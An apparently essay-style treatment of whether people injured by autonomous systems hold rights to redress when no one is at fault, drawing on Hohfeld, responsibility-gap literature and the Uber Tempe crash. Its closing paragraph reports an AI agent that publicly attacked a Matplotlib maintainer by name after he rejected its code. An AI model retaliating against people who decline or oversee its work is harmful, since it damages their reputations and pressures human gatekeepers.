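# Rights held against no one when autonomous systems cause harm

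## Claim-rights, duties and a harm with no one to answer for it

A claim-right is a right that someone else do something or refrain from doing it, such as a lender's right to repayment or a pedestrian's right that drivers not run her down. Legal theorists usually hold that for every such right, some other party owes the right-holder a duty. An autonomous system, meaning a machine or program that selects its actions without a human approving each one, can injure a person even though nobody was careless. The injured person may then seem to have a right to redress that no one has a duty to honour, contrary to the usual view. Whether such a right can exist is a question in the philosophy of law. Legislators and tort law, the branch of law that deals with injuries between private parties, address the separate question of who ought to pay.

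In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot travelling on the pavement turns into the path of a pedestrian, Ana, and knocks her down. She loses 200,000 euros in medical bills and missed earnings. The developer tested the robot properly, the operator maintained it properly, and the user, who had ordered the delivery, did nothing unusual, so all three took reasonable care. Ten thousand of these robots are in use and they cause one such injury a year, so 20 euros per robot per year would cover such losses. To keep the case simple, no statute, contract or insurance policy yet obliges anyone to pay when nobody was at fault.

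Most people would say that Ana has a right to be compensated for her loss. Whether they are correct depends largely on what they mean by "right".

### Hohfeld's four pairs

The standard way to sort this out comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) complained that judges and scholars used the word "right" for four different things and reasoned badly because they confused them. He thought it useless to define the basic legal relations formally, so he arranged them in pairs and worked through examples. Each pair describes a single relation between two parties, once from each party's side. The table uses the now common names "liberty" and "no-claim" for what Hohfeld called "privilege" and "no-right".

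| Ana has | The other party has | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | Ana has a claim that the operator keep the robot's brakes in order. The operator owes her that duty. |
| a liberty | a no-claim | Ana may walk on the pavement. The operator has no claim that she stay off it. |
| a power | a liability | Ana can bring a lawsuit and so oblige the operator to answer it. The operator is exposed to her doing so. |
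| an immunity | a disability | The operator cannot cancel Ana's claims by putting a notice on the robot. It lacks the power. |

Hohfeld uses "liability" to mean exposure to someone else's power, which can exist before any duty does. He cites a Virginia statute that made most free white men "liable to serve as jurors", though it put no one under a duty until a court called him. Lawyers more often use the word to mean a legal duty to pay, and it has that meaning from here on.

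The difference between a claim and a liberty matters most for Ana. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't promise not to interfere. He is at liberty to eat it, but if one of them holds the dish so tightly that he gets nothing, they have violated no claim of his. Similarly, Ana is at liberty to ask the operator for 200,000 euros and to keep the money if it comes, but it doesn't follow that the operator has to send it. Hohfeld caught an eminent English judge, Lord Lindley, making this kind of mistake. Lindley had moved, without argument, from a man's liberty to deal with others to a general duty on everyone not to prevent him. Whether others should have such a duty is, Hohfeld wrote, "ultimately a question of justice and policy".

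According to Hohfeld, every traveller in the country has a power over an innkeeper. By turning up and offering to pay, she can put him under a duty to take her in, but he has no such duty to her until she does.

### Owing a duty to someone

Correlativity is the thesis that a claim-right and its matching duty always exist together, as two sides of one relation. Kramer (2025), in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights*, states that each entails the other. If John has a claim that Mary pay him £100, then Mary owes John a duty to pay it, and if she owes him that duty, he has the claim. Wenar (2005), in *The Nature of Rights*, reworks much of Hohfeld's scheme but keeps correlativity, and applies it to moral and customary rights as well as legal ones.

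The duty has to be owed *to* somebody. A rich man may have a moral duty to give to charity without owing it to any particular person. If he gives nothing he does wrong, but it is hard to name anyone he has wronged. By contrast, someone who breaks a promise wrongs the person she made it to. Philosophers call the promisor's duty a directed duty, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, a breach of one calls, other things being equal, for apology and compensation. Ana wants both, and a general duty on society to have fewer accidents, owed to nobody in particular, would not give her either.

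Kramer imagines a country whose laws require well-paid adults to give each living parent $5,000 a year, and also to report their parents to the security services for grumbling about the government. Both duties concern the parents, but the children owe only the payment to them. Two theories try to explain what makes a duty owed to one person and not another.

On Kramer's version of the interest theory, a party holds the claim-right when it is the sort of being that can hold rights and the duty by its nature protects some feature of the party's situation that is usually good, on balance, for a being of that kind. Receiving money, for example, is usually good for parents, while being denounced usually isn't. On the will theory, a party holds the claim-right when it is both able and authorised to keep the duty in force or cancel it before a breach, to pursue or drop the matter after one, and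 to insist on or waive any remedy a court orders. H.L.A. Hart, the theory's best-known modern defender, described a right-holder with this control as "a small-scale sovereign" over the other person's conduct.

Both theories have difficult cases. The will theory cannot account for rights that their holders are unable to waive, such as the right not to be enslaved, or for the rights of infants and people in a coma. If the robot had left Ana comatose, a strict will theorist would have to say that she held no claim-right at all, even against a grossly careless operator. The interest theory has trouble with people who stand to gain from a duty owed to someone else. A man has a strong interest in the lottery paying out on his wife's winning ticket, but he has no right that it pay her.

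In the forms just given, both theories start from an existing duty and ask who holds the right that goes with it. For Ana, this matters more than their disagreement. If somebody had a duty to repair her loss, the interest theory would count it as a duty to her, since it would protect her health and income. The will theory would agree, provided that she could sue, settle or let the matter drop. Neither theory creates the duty. Joseph Raz's well-known version of the interest theory comes closer, because on his account a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding another person or persons to be under a duty. But the interest has to be *sufficient*. Ana's interest in two hundred thousand euros is certainly weighty, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* calls it a common misstep to treat a weighty interest as if it were already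 a right.

### What the robot did to Ana's rights

Ana's right not to be injured is a primary right, while a right to repair, explanation or apology after an injury is a remedial right. When someone violates a primary right, private law usually gives the victim a remedial right against the violator, typically to compensation, and the standing to sue for it.

The two differ in whom they bind. In *Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1919), which collected his articles, Hohfeld insisted on distinguishing a primary right against people at large from the secondary right that its violation creates against a particular person. He also held that a right "against the world" is a great many separate claims, each matched by one person's duty. So before the accident, everyone who might have hurt Ana owed her a duty not to. Afterwards she needs a claim against a particular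 person, usually whoever violated the primary right.

Whether she has a remedial right depends on the exact content of her primary right. If it is a right that other people take reasonable care not to injure her, then on the facts of the case everybody honoured it, and there is no violation to give rise to a remedial right. If it is instead a right that nobody's robot injure her at all, however careful the owner, then whoever held the matching duty has broken it, blamelessly, and owes her repair. That would solve the puzzle, but only because some identified party already had a duty that did not depend on fault. Legislatures and courts can impose such duties, which are known as strict liability. The assumption that no law yet requires payment without fault rules out this solution for now.

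At first sight, a robot that knocks Ana down seems to be under no legal duty, and so unable to violate her right. Hohfeld quotes the jurist John Chipman Gray on a similar case, a town ordinance that lets the constable kill any dog without a collar. Gray remarked that the constable may gain a legal right, but the dogs do not come under a legal duty to wear collars.

It would be too quick to say that without fault there can be no remedy. Many philosophers distinguish *infringing* a right, which is just failing to do what it requires, from *violating* it, which is infringing it without justification. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), an American case, a shipowner kept his vessel tied to another man's dock during a storm and damaged the dock. On one reading of the decision he was justified in staying and still had to pay for the damage. So a party can act rightly and owe compensation all the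 same. But the court in *Vincent* had in front of it someone who had saved his own property at the expense of his neighbour's, and no one made a choice of that kind about Ana. (An operator that sends out ten thousand robots knowing the injury rate is perhaps not so very different, and some arguments for strict liability begin there. It takes an argument, though. The facts of the accident alone don't settle it.)

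Ana was clearly harmed. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, while a wrong is a breach of duty. A trespasser who crosses a lawn without damaging it wrongs the owner without harming her, and a branch blown down by the wind can harm a passer-by without wronging him. In Kramer's terms, someone who has only a no-claim regarding another person's act is unprotected against it, and the act does not wrong her, however much it harms her. If Ana has only a no-claim to the payment, the operator would not wrong her by refusing to pay.

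On Wenar's account, a moral claim, like a legal one, needs some party with a duty to the claimant. Legal rights come from the law of some place and moral rights from moral reasons, so Ana could have a moral right to repair that no court recognises, but someone would still have to owe her that repair. Her case also differs from that of a legal right that no court will enforce, such as a debt too old to sue on, because the debtor there still owes the money and in Ana's case there is no debtor. Ana's friends may be right that her treatment is unjust, but they still have to say who is treating her unjustly.

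Another suggestion is that Ana should ask for something other than compensation. Wenar sorts claim-rights by what they do for their holders. Some protect them from harm, some provide for them when they are in need, and some entitle them to a specific performance, which may be compensatory. Ana's primary right is one of protection, and the remedial right she seeks would be to a compensatory performance. If she asked for the same 200,000 euros because she is now ill and cannot work, she would be asking for provision. That would be a sensible request, but it would no longer depend on the robot having harmed her, and a neighbour who was equally ill from a virus would have an equally good case.

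### The puzzle, step by step

Let *x* stand for any party whatever: the developer, the operator, the user, an insurer, the state, a passer-by.

1. Ana has a claim that *x* repair her loss if and only if *x* owes Ana a duty to repair it. This is correlativity.
2. *x* owes Ana that duty if and only if *x* is not at liberty, as far as Ana is concerned, to leave the loss unrepaired. On Hohfeld's scheme, a duty to do something and a liberty not to do it are each other's negation.
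3. No *x* owes Ana the duty.
4. So every *x* is at liberty to leave the loss unrepaired (from 2 and 3).
5. So there is no *x* against whom Ana has a claim to repair (from 1 and 3).
6. A claim-right to repair must be a claim against some *x*. So Ana has no claim-right to repair.

*C(x)* stands for Ana's claim against *x*, *D(x)* for the duty *x* owes her and *L(x)* for the liberty of *x* not to repair. The premises *C(x) ↔ D(x)*, *D(x) ↔ ¬L(x)* and *∀x ¬D(x)* validly entail both *∀x L(x)* and *¬∃x C(x)*. Step 4 is weaker than it sounds, because Hohfeld specified that a liberty negates only a duty of the opposite content. An operator that is at liberty not to pay Ana is normally also at liberty to pay her, and might do so out of decency or to protect its reputation.

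Correlativity is the premise that philosophers are most likely to attack, but the argument needs only a small part of it. *Rights Correlativity* (Frydrych, 2017) separates three easily confused questions: whether a right and its duty mirror each other in structure, whether one can exist without the other, and whether one is the reason for the other. Only the second matters here. Even if people have duties to Ana *because* she has rights, the conclusion follows as long as neither the right nor the duty can exist without the other. Some philosophers deny this, pointing to rights that seem to exist before anyone holds the corresponding duty.

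Step 3 can also be challenged, because it assumes a lot. It treats Ana's accident as a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should answer though no one meets the usual conditions of responsibility. It also assumes that no one owes her repair on any other ground. Someone who is more certain of Ana's right than of step 3 can legitimately keep correlativity, reject step 3, and conclude that somebody must owe her repair. The drawback is that this inference doesn't identify who owes it.

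For anyone who accepts all the premises, there are three things that talk of Ana's "right against no one" might amount to.

Saying that Ana has a right might simply be a mistake. People who say it may mean that they are sorry for her, or that it would be good if someone helped, and neither of these is a claim. Hohfeld's article is largely a catalogue of similar slips by distinguished judges, so the mistake would not be surprising. The drawback of this view is that it puts Ana in the same position as the man under the falling branch as far as repair goes. Some will think that this is correct, and that what Ana suffered was bad luck.

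The word "right" might instead refer to another kind of entitlement. Of Hohfeld's remaining three, a bare liberty to ask for money gives Ana too little, and an immunity only preserves what she already has. A power would give her more. If she could file a form with some institution and so put it under a duty to pay her, she would be like the traveller at the inn, who has something valuable before anyone owes her a room. But a power also has a correlative. The traveller's power requires an innkeeper, and a power against nobody faces the same problem as a claim against nobody. So if the right is against no one, it has to be an entitlement outside Hohfeld's table, and whoever believes in it has to explain what it does for Ana.

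The remaining possibility is that asserting the right means demanding that someone create a duty. Hohfeld's scheme allows this, provided the duty has a bearer. He noted that legal relations can change through events no one controls as well as through people's choices, so a legislature could make the accident itself create the duty. When the robot hits Ana, a party named in the statute would then owe her 200,000 euros, whether or not that party had been careful. But the demand for such a law must also be addressed to someone. John Stuart Mill defined a right as something that a person has "a valid claim on society" to protect, which would make society the addressee, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights treats this as a definition made to fit Mill's utilitarianism, not as an account of what people ordinarily mean. If the legislature owes Ana a duty to act, she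 has an orthodox claim-right after all, though to legislation rather than to the money. If it owes her no such duty, she has an argument for a new law, perhaps a very good one, but the legislature does not wrong her by ignoring it.

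## How autonomous systems can leave a harm without a duty-bearer

The argument that Ana has no claim-right to repair assumes that nobody owes it to her. Since 2004 philosophers have debated a related idea, that nobody is *responsible* for some of the things autonomous systems do. In this debate responsibility mostly means being open to blame or having to answer for what happened, and people can owe money without being responsible in this sense. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan, for example, may have to repay it without having done anything wrong. People confuse owing with being responsible because private law so often makes the responsible party pay.

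### Who meets the usual conditions

*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), an overview of the field, lists causal control, relevant knowledge and the opportunity to act otherwise among the conditions people look for before holding someone responsible. Responsibility also requires agency, here meaning the capacity to understand reasons and answer for acting on them. The table applies agency, knowledge, control and causation to Ana's accident.

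| | Agency | Knowledge | Control | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | yes | could not predict this turn | none once the robot was on the street | wrote the software, long before |
| Operator | yes | knew the injury rate, but not when or whom | could keep the robot in the depot, but did not steer it | sent the robot out |
| User | yes | knew of no danger | chose only the delivery | placed the order |
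| Robot | selects actions, but cannot answer for them | has sensor data, but no grasp of why injuring Ana matters | steered | struck her |

The people are all agents, but none of them foresaw or steered this particular turn. The robot steered, but it is not the sort of thing that can answer for its steering. (A legislature could make it a legal person with a bank account. That might get Ana paid, but it would not give the robot any understanding of what it had done.)

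Causation is the condition that least clearly fails. Ana would have escaped injury if the developer had never written the software, if the operator had kept the robot in the depot or if the user had cooked at home. She would also have escaped it by staying indoors, so causal contribution alone cannot make someone responsible. The link from the developer to the injury looks weak mainly because the robot selected the turn after the developer had finished its work. And when dozens of engineers and suppliers contribute, each can plausibly say that their part made almost no difference.

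Failing to meet a condition for responsibility, such as having control, excuses someone only if they are not at fault for the failure. A developer that releases an untested update has no control at the moment of the crash, but it remains responsible because it should have known better than to release the update.

### Matthias and Sparrow

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with operating manuals. When a manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, the operator gains control of it and therefore becomes responsible for it. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold, because no manual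 can specify what it will do.

His example is close to Ana's case. Sony had been selling a robot dog, AIBO, which could learn new ways of walking. Matthias imagines an advanced version that learns by trial and error that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child in the family's apartment. Sony did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on.

The example draws on a history of programmers gradually losing control. The programmer of a conventional program writes every line and can find every error. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, an engineer can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and observe what it does. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error in the environment where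 it operates, so test results go out of date as the system changes. Such a system also has to make mistakes to improve, so its designer must permit errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what they do, and that holding people responsible anyway would be unjust.

This argument is fairly persuasive about blame. But Matthias says early on that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, and his abstract goes from "cannot be held morally responsible" to "or liable" without a separate argument. Two of his footnotes suggest why one is needed. In the first, he notes that societies use taxation and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. In the second, he considers the reply that manufacturers can at least predict behaviour statistically, for instance that 97 per cent of elevators run close to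 their best performance, and dismisses this as no use in deciding who is responsible. He may be right about blame, but a statistic is what is needed to set payments, and the figure of 20 euros per robot came from one.

In *Killer robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He asks whom we should hold responsible when such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, and rules out each candidate in turn.

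The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. The more the weapon learns from experience, the less they can predict or control what it does, and the more blaming them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow replies that armies want these weapons because, unlike shells, they select their own targets. To the extent that the weapon really does choose, he thinks it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for the choice. Holding the machine responsible makes sense only if we could punish it, and punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to pity or remorse. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, and sending it to war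 would defeat the purpose of using machines to spare soldiers.

Sparrow's starting point matters more for Ana than his process of elimination. He holds that the relatives of people killed in war are "entitled to an answer as to why they died", which includes knowing who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. In this report's terms, this is a remedial right to an explanation. If his process of elimination works, it is also a right against no one, which correlativity rules out. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes. So even before anyone has died, the relatives' entitlement gives an identifiable party, the army, a reason not to deploy the weapon.

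The same reasoning could support a ban on delivery robots, though less strongly. Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody we can justly hold responsible, but objects to weapons that make this normal. One injury a year among ten thousand robots is perhaps closer to the accidents he accepts. And a ban would protect future pedestrians but would not compensate Ana.

### Why a storm leaves no gap

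If a storm destroys a house after everyone took reasonable precautions, the owner may well want someone to blame. As Da Silva points out, all sides in the debate agree that it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to be morally responsible. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers a definition that separates this case from a responsibility gap. A gap exists if and only if:

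1. a merely minimal agent does *x*;
2. no one is responsible for *x*;
3. had a human person done *x*, that person would be responsible for it.

A merely minimal agent can form beliefs, decide and act, at least in a thin sense, but cannot be responsible for what it does. A storm cannot be responsible either, but it is not a minimal agent because it doesn't decide anything.

Under condition 3, whether Ana's accident leaves a responsibility gap depends on its details. The test is whether a human courier pushing a handcart would be responsible if he had turned into her path with the same information the robot had. If he should have looked first, he would be responsible, so the robot's turn leaves a gap. If a sudden glare would have blinded any careful courier, he would have an excuse, and the robot's turn was an ordinary accident that leaves no gap. Ana's bills come to 200,000 euros in both cases,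 so whether a gap exists does not determine how badly she needs repair or whether anyone ought to provide it.

Himmelreich concedes that his definition also covers animals, so a dog bite can leave a responsibility gap, and he hesitates to call gaps a problem as such. His main aim is to show that Sparrow and Matthias overlook a kind of control. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if she gave a certain order and would not occur if she didn't. She may not control which column of soldiers a drone attacks, but she controls whether people face the risk of a wrongful attack at all. Himmelreich thinks this is enough to ground her responsibility in part.

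Ana's operator has the same sort of control. It decides whether to send the robots out, and so whether pedestrians face a small risk from them. Ana can therefore fairly ask it why the robots are on the pavement. Having this control doesn't show that the operator did wrong, because running a small risk for a good purpose can be reasonable, and in her case it was. But Himmelreich's argument undermines the claim that the operator had nothing to do with what happened, which would have been its best reason for refusing to discuss payment.

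### Four gaps, and which of them concern Ana

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers several problems. They call the one Matthias described the *culpability gap*, in which something has gone wrong but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Their example is an automated car. One company builds the car, a second supplies its digital systems and a third the machine learning, other people's driving provides the data, and public agencies set standards and license the driver. Any of these may contribute to an avoidable crash that none could reasonably have predicted. Large bureaucracies produced the same difficulty, known as "the problem of many hands", long before machine learning, and software mainly makes it more opaque.

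A *moral accountability gap* arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis because software produced it. A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, for instance because it relies on a private company's system that outsiders cannot easily examine. An *active responsibility gap* arises when the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it, as when engineers consider only the technical benefits of their product.

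Ana's case is stipulated to contain a culpability gap. It may contain a moral accountability gap if nobody can reconstruct why the robot turned, in which case she lacks the explanation she wants as well as the money. Public accountability would also be at issue if a city had licensed the fleet. But an active responsibility gap would probably change the case entirely, because a developer that never thought about pedestrians has not taken reasonable care, and the gap is then its neglect of a duty it already has.

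Da Silva doubts that the four gaps should be grouped together. They have different causes, and closing one can leave the others open. He notes that an explanation does not obviously fill a culpability gap where the perceived need is for redress. He prefers to speak of a mismatch between how much responsibility can be attributed under leading theories and how much people strongly intuit that someone should bear. This has the advantage of covering cases in which several people are each a little responsible and their shares seem too small for the disaster.

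Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn that culpability gaps will leave victims less likely to receive compensation. That is true wherever the law makes compensation depend on finding a culprit, but the law could be different.

### Responsibility gaps and duty gaps

In 1979 an Air New Zealand jet crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. A Royal Commission blamed the mistaken flight path more on the airline's incompetent procedures than on the individuals who made the mistake. *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* (Collins 2017) uses the crash to distinguish responsibility gaps from duty gaps. A responsibility gap is backward-looking and exists when blame, control, agency or causation cannot be attributed to anyone to the extent that seems called for. There is a forward-looking duty gap when the harm needs a remedy but nothing yet justifies requiring any particular person to provide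 one.

Collins thinks duty gaps arise from responsibility gaps but are easier to deal with. Blame has to fit what a person did, so if the operator took proper care, no statute or agreement can make it true that the operator was careless. But a duty can rest on other things, such as a promise or a role, so people can acquire one without having done anything wrong.

Collins's own proposal relies on commitments. Suppose two or more people have committed themselves to one another to support some permissible end, and someone's reasonable pursuit of it causes harm. If no individual's wrongdoing can justify a duty to repair that harm, everyone who made the commitment has a duty to bear some of the burden. She compares this to insurance that people opt into by exchanging commitments. If you and I pledge to each other to cut our carbon emissions, I should help to mend your bicycle tyre when you take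 up cycling. I should also help if you injure someone while cycling carefully, but I have no such duty if you ride recklessly.

The obvious objection is that this is unfair to people who did nothing. The philosopher David Miller gives the example of Bert, who steals Anne's money and runs away. It would be bizarre to say that Charles must compensate her. Collins answers that we have to weigh unfairness among the members of a group against the harm to outsiders. Airline staff should not have to become destitute for the sake of the victims' families, but it may be reasonable for them to forgo a pay rise. She also rejects the idea that whoever is rich or has benefited should pay. Even if the Erebus crash had driven passengers to the Australian airline Qantas, Qantas would not owe the families anything.

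Her conditions fit Ana's accident surprisingly well. The developer and the operator presumably have a contract, the end is permissible, both acted reasonably, and no individual wrong explains the injury. The user, who ordered a delivery, has probably committed himself only to paying for it.

This duty may not give Ana a claim-right, because Collins describes it as owed *in part* to the people with whom one exchanged commitments. To the extent that the operator owes it to the developer, Ana merely stands to benefit, like the man whose wife holds the winning lottery ticket. She has a claim only if the operator also owes the duty to her, and the commitments between the two companies don't obviously explain why it would. Filling a duty gap therefore requires that someone acquire the duty and owe it to the victim.

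Two years later, Collins's *Collective Responsibility Gaps* distinguished causal, moral and prospective responsibility, the last of which concerns what someone has to do from now on. Someone may still have a prospective responsibility even if nobody is morally responsible. So the absence of blame alone does not establish the premise that nobody owes Ana repair.

### The sceptics

Several philosophers think the responsibility gap is rare, harmless or unreal. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks those who believe in the gap to say more precisely when it occurs. People who deploy a system carelessly or maliciously are responsible for the results, however autonomous the system is. He argues that it is unclear which cases remain once we set those aside.

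This is a good reason to examine any supposed gap closely, since companies have an interest in claiming that nobody could have known. It is a weaker reason to forget about Ana, because even if carelessness explains ninety-nine accidents out of a hundred, the victim of the other one is no better off. The proportions will probably also shift: as companies eliminate careless mistakes, a larger share of the remaining accidents will be ones that care did not prevent.

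Daniel Tigard objects that the debate takes too narrow a view of responsibility. According to Da Silva, Tigard thinks that other practices, such as demanding and giving reasons, can deal with some apparent gaps in accountability. But Da Silva observes that recognising several forms of responsibility can also multiply the gaps, since any of the forms might be missing. Tigard's suggestion works best when the victim wants only an explanation.

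Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and claims that there is too much responsibility. He starts with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would be appalled if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. Kiener infers that the child's parents are entitled to an answer from the driver, who must acknowledge his part in the accident, say what precautions he took and assure them that he meant no disrespect. The answer can be brief, and sometimes an apology is enough.

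On Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner to explain why the obligation survives a blameless failure to meet it. If something legitimately prevents a father from taking his children to the beach today, his reason to take them persists as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow, making it up to them in another way or at least apologising.

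When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, the people who might be answerable include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. If many of them helped to cause the death and had obligations to guard against it, many of them are answerable. For Kiener, the difficulty is then how to deal with so many answerable people in practice.

Kiener admits that he has no knockdown argument, only what he takes to be the best explanation of cases like the lorry driver's. Someone who agrees with Sparrow could resist at the causal step, since the lorry driver was driving and the interface designer was at home in bed. But suppose that Kiener is right. Because answerability is a relation between those who owe an answer and those entitled to it, Ana would have orthodox claim-rights against perhaps a dozen people. None of them would be a right to 200,000 euros. What she could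 demand is an explanation and an acknowledgement, and Kiener expressly distinguishes this from strict liability. His view is therefore a serious answer to Sparrow's bereaved relatives and only half an answer to Ana. (Gardner's children might get compensation, which suggests that one could push the argument further than Kiener does.)

Other critics think the debate has focused on the wrong problem. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are blameless and that, where blame is appropriate, it belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, the real problem is a "control gap", in which a machine falls short of the control it ought to exhibit and so poses an unacceptable risk. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call the concept of a responsibility gap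 incoherent and propose a "duty of moral control" in its place. This directs attention to preventing accidents, where there is plenty to do. But a robot can meet every reasonable standard of risk and still hit someone, and Ana's difficulty begins when no one is to blame for the harm.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, revises the concept by splitting it in two. An *epistemic responsibility gap* exists when it is hard to identify who is to blame, and a *control misalignment* exists when control is wrongly distributed. This is an improvement, because not knowing who did something differs from there being nobody who did it. But if everyone behaved properly and the robot was as safe as it should have been, Ana's loss appears to fit neither category. The revision makes sense for people who want to assign blame or design better machines, but anyone trying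 to find out who owes Ana money will still need the idea of a duty gap.

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues for leaving some of them open. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Such a choice burdens the person who makes it and exposes her to blame whichever option she picks. If a machine decides instead, nobody bears that burden, and Danaher counts this as a benefit to weigh against the loss of responsibility.

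His argument is strongest where the choice really is tragic and people have agreed beforehand to hand it over. Turning into a pedestrian's path doesn't meet those conditions. Even in the ventilator case, a hospital could spare its doctors the blame and still owe the dead patient's family an explanation or financial support, so one can welcome the responsibility gap without welcoming a duty gap.

### The "Accountability Horizon"

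*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a theorem that, beyond a certain level of machine autonomy, responsibility cannot be legitimately assigned to individuals. If the theorem held generally, Königs and the other sceptics would be wrong, so its assumptions are worth examining.

The theorem concerns groups of people and AI agents that influence one another in a loop, as when a trading program reacts to a human trader who is reacting to the program. Every outcome has a fixed stock of responsibility, divided into individual shares. The authors require that:

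- only agents who causally affected the outcome receive a share;
- no agent's share exceeds the probability that, given what it did and knew, the outcome would occur;
- at least one share is more than trivial;
- the shares add up to 1.

In one model, a machine's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what humans would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Let *Λ* be the lowest autonomy score among the machines in the loop. If the model is right, nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *Λ*. Each agent's share of responsibility for those outcomes is capped at the same figure, so the shares of *n* agents come to at most *n*(1 − *Λ*). They can add up to 1 only if *Λ* ≤ 1 − 1/*n*, which is about 0.67 for three agents. In a hypothetical trading system with three agents and *Λ* = 0.70,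 the shares come to at most 3 × 0.30 = 0.90, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The gap in responsibility comes almost entirely from capping each party's responsibility by foresight. Consider a driver who runs a red light knowing that she has a one in a hundred chance of hitting somebody, and does. Under the cap she bears at most a hundredth of the responsibility for the collision, which no court and few moral philosophers would accept. Ana's accident is rarer still. If the developer, the operator and the user each put the chance of this robot injuring someone this year at one in ten thousand, together they can bear at most 0.0003 of the responsibility. The robot's autonomy isn't the cause, since the same would be true of a wheelbarrow that rolls away once in ten thousand years of use. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that legitimate assignments always exist below their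 threshold and wherever there is no feedback loop, but their proof assumes that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1, which is not true for rare accidents.

If an outcome is almost certain whatever the machines do, everyone can foresee it, so autonomy alone cannot keep foresight below 1 − *Λ*.

The model can also assign shares of responsibility to machines, so a "legitimate" assignment might give a third of the responsibility to a program that cannot apologise or pay. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, and that courts can hold several defendants collectively liable for a harm that cannot be divided. They used 3,000 randomly generated groups to test whether the model behaves as its equations predict, and they say this does not validate it for real systems.

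The theorem supports only the conclusion that dividing responsibility among individuals in proportion to what each could foresee may leave some of it unassigned. That is a reason to doubt that responsibility must be divided this way. A legislature could still give the operator a duty to pay Ana in full.

### Missing, unidentified and unreachable

People say there is "nobody to hold to account" in three different situations. A duty-bearer is *missing* if no one owes the duty, as in Ana's case. A duty-bearer is *unidentified* if someone owes the duty but the victim can't find out or prove who. A duty-bearer is *unreachable* if the victim knows who owes the duty but can't make them perform it. Only a missing duty-bearer conflicts with correlativity, since someone still owes the duty in the other two situations.

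The best-known death involving a self-driving car is often treated as an example of a responsibility gap. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The Board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers.

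Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within about two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging the company with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

In Tempe, the family knew which company and driver were involved, and the company had the money to pay and did. The facts support Königs, since investigators found carelessness at several levels. They also show that blame and compensation can fall on different parties. The company paid the family but faced no charges, while the criminal case was against an employee. The settlement does not show that Uber had a legal duty to pay. Companies settle for many reasons, and because Uber settled privately and early, no court ruled on what it owed the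 family.

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, rejected it because the project wanted a human behind such contributions. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name, accusing him of prejudice and speculating about his motives. Shambaugh, who described the incident on his own blog, did not know at first who was running the agent.

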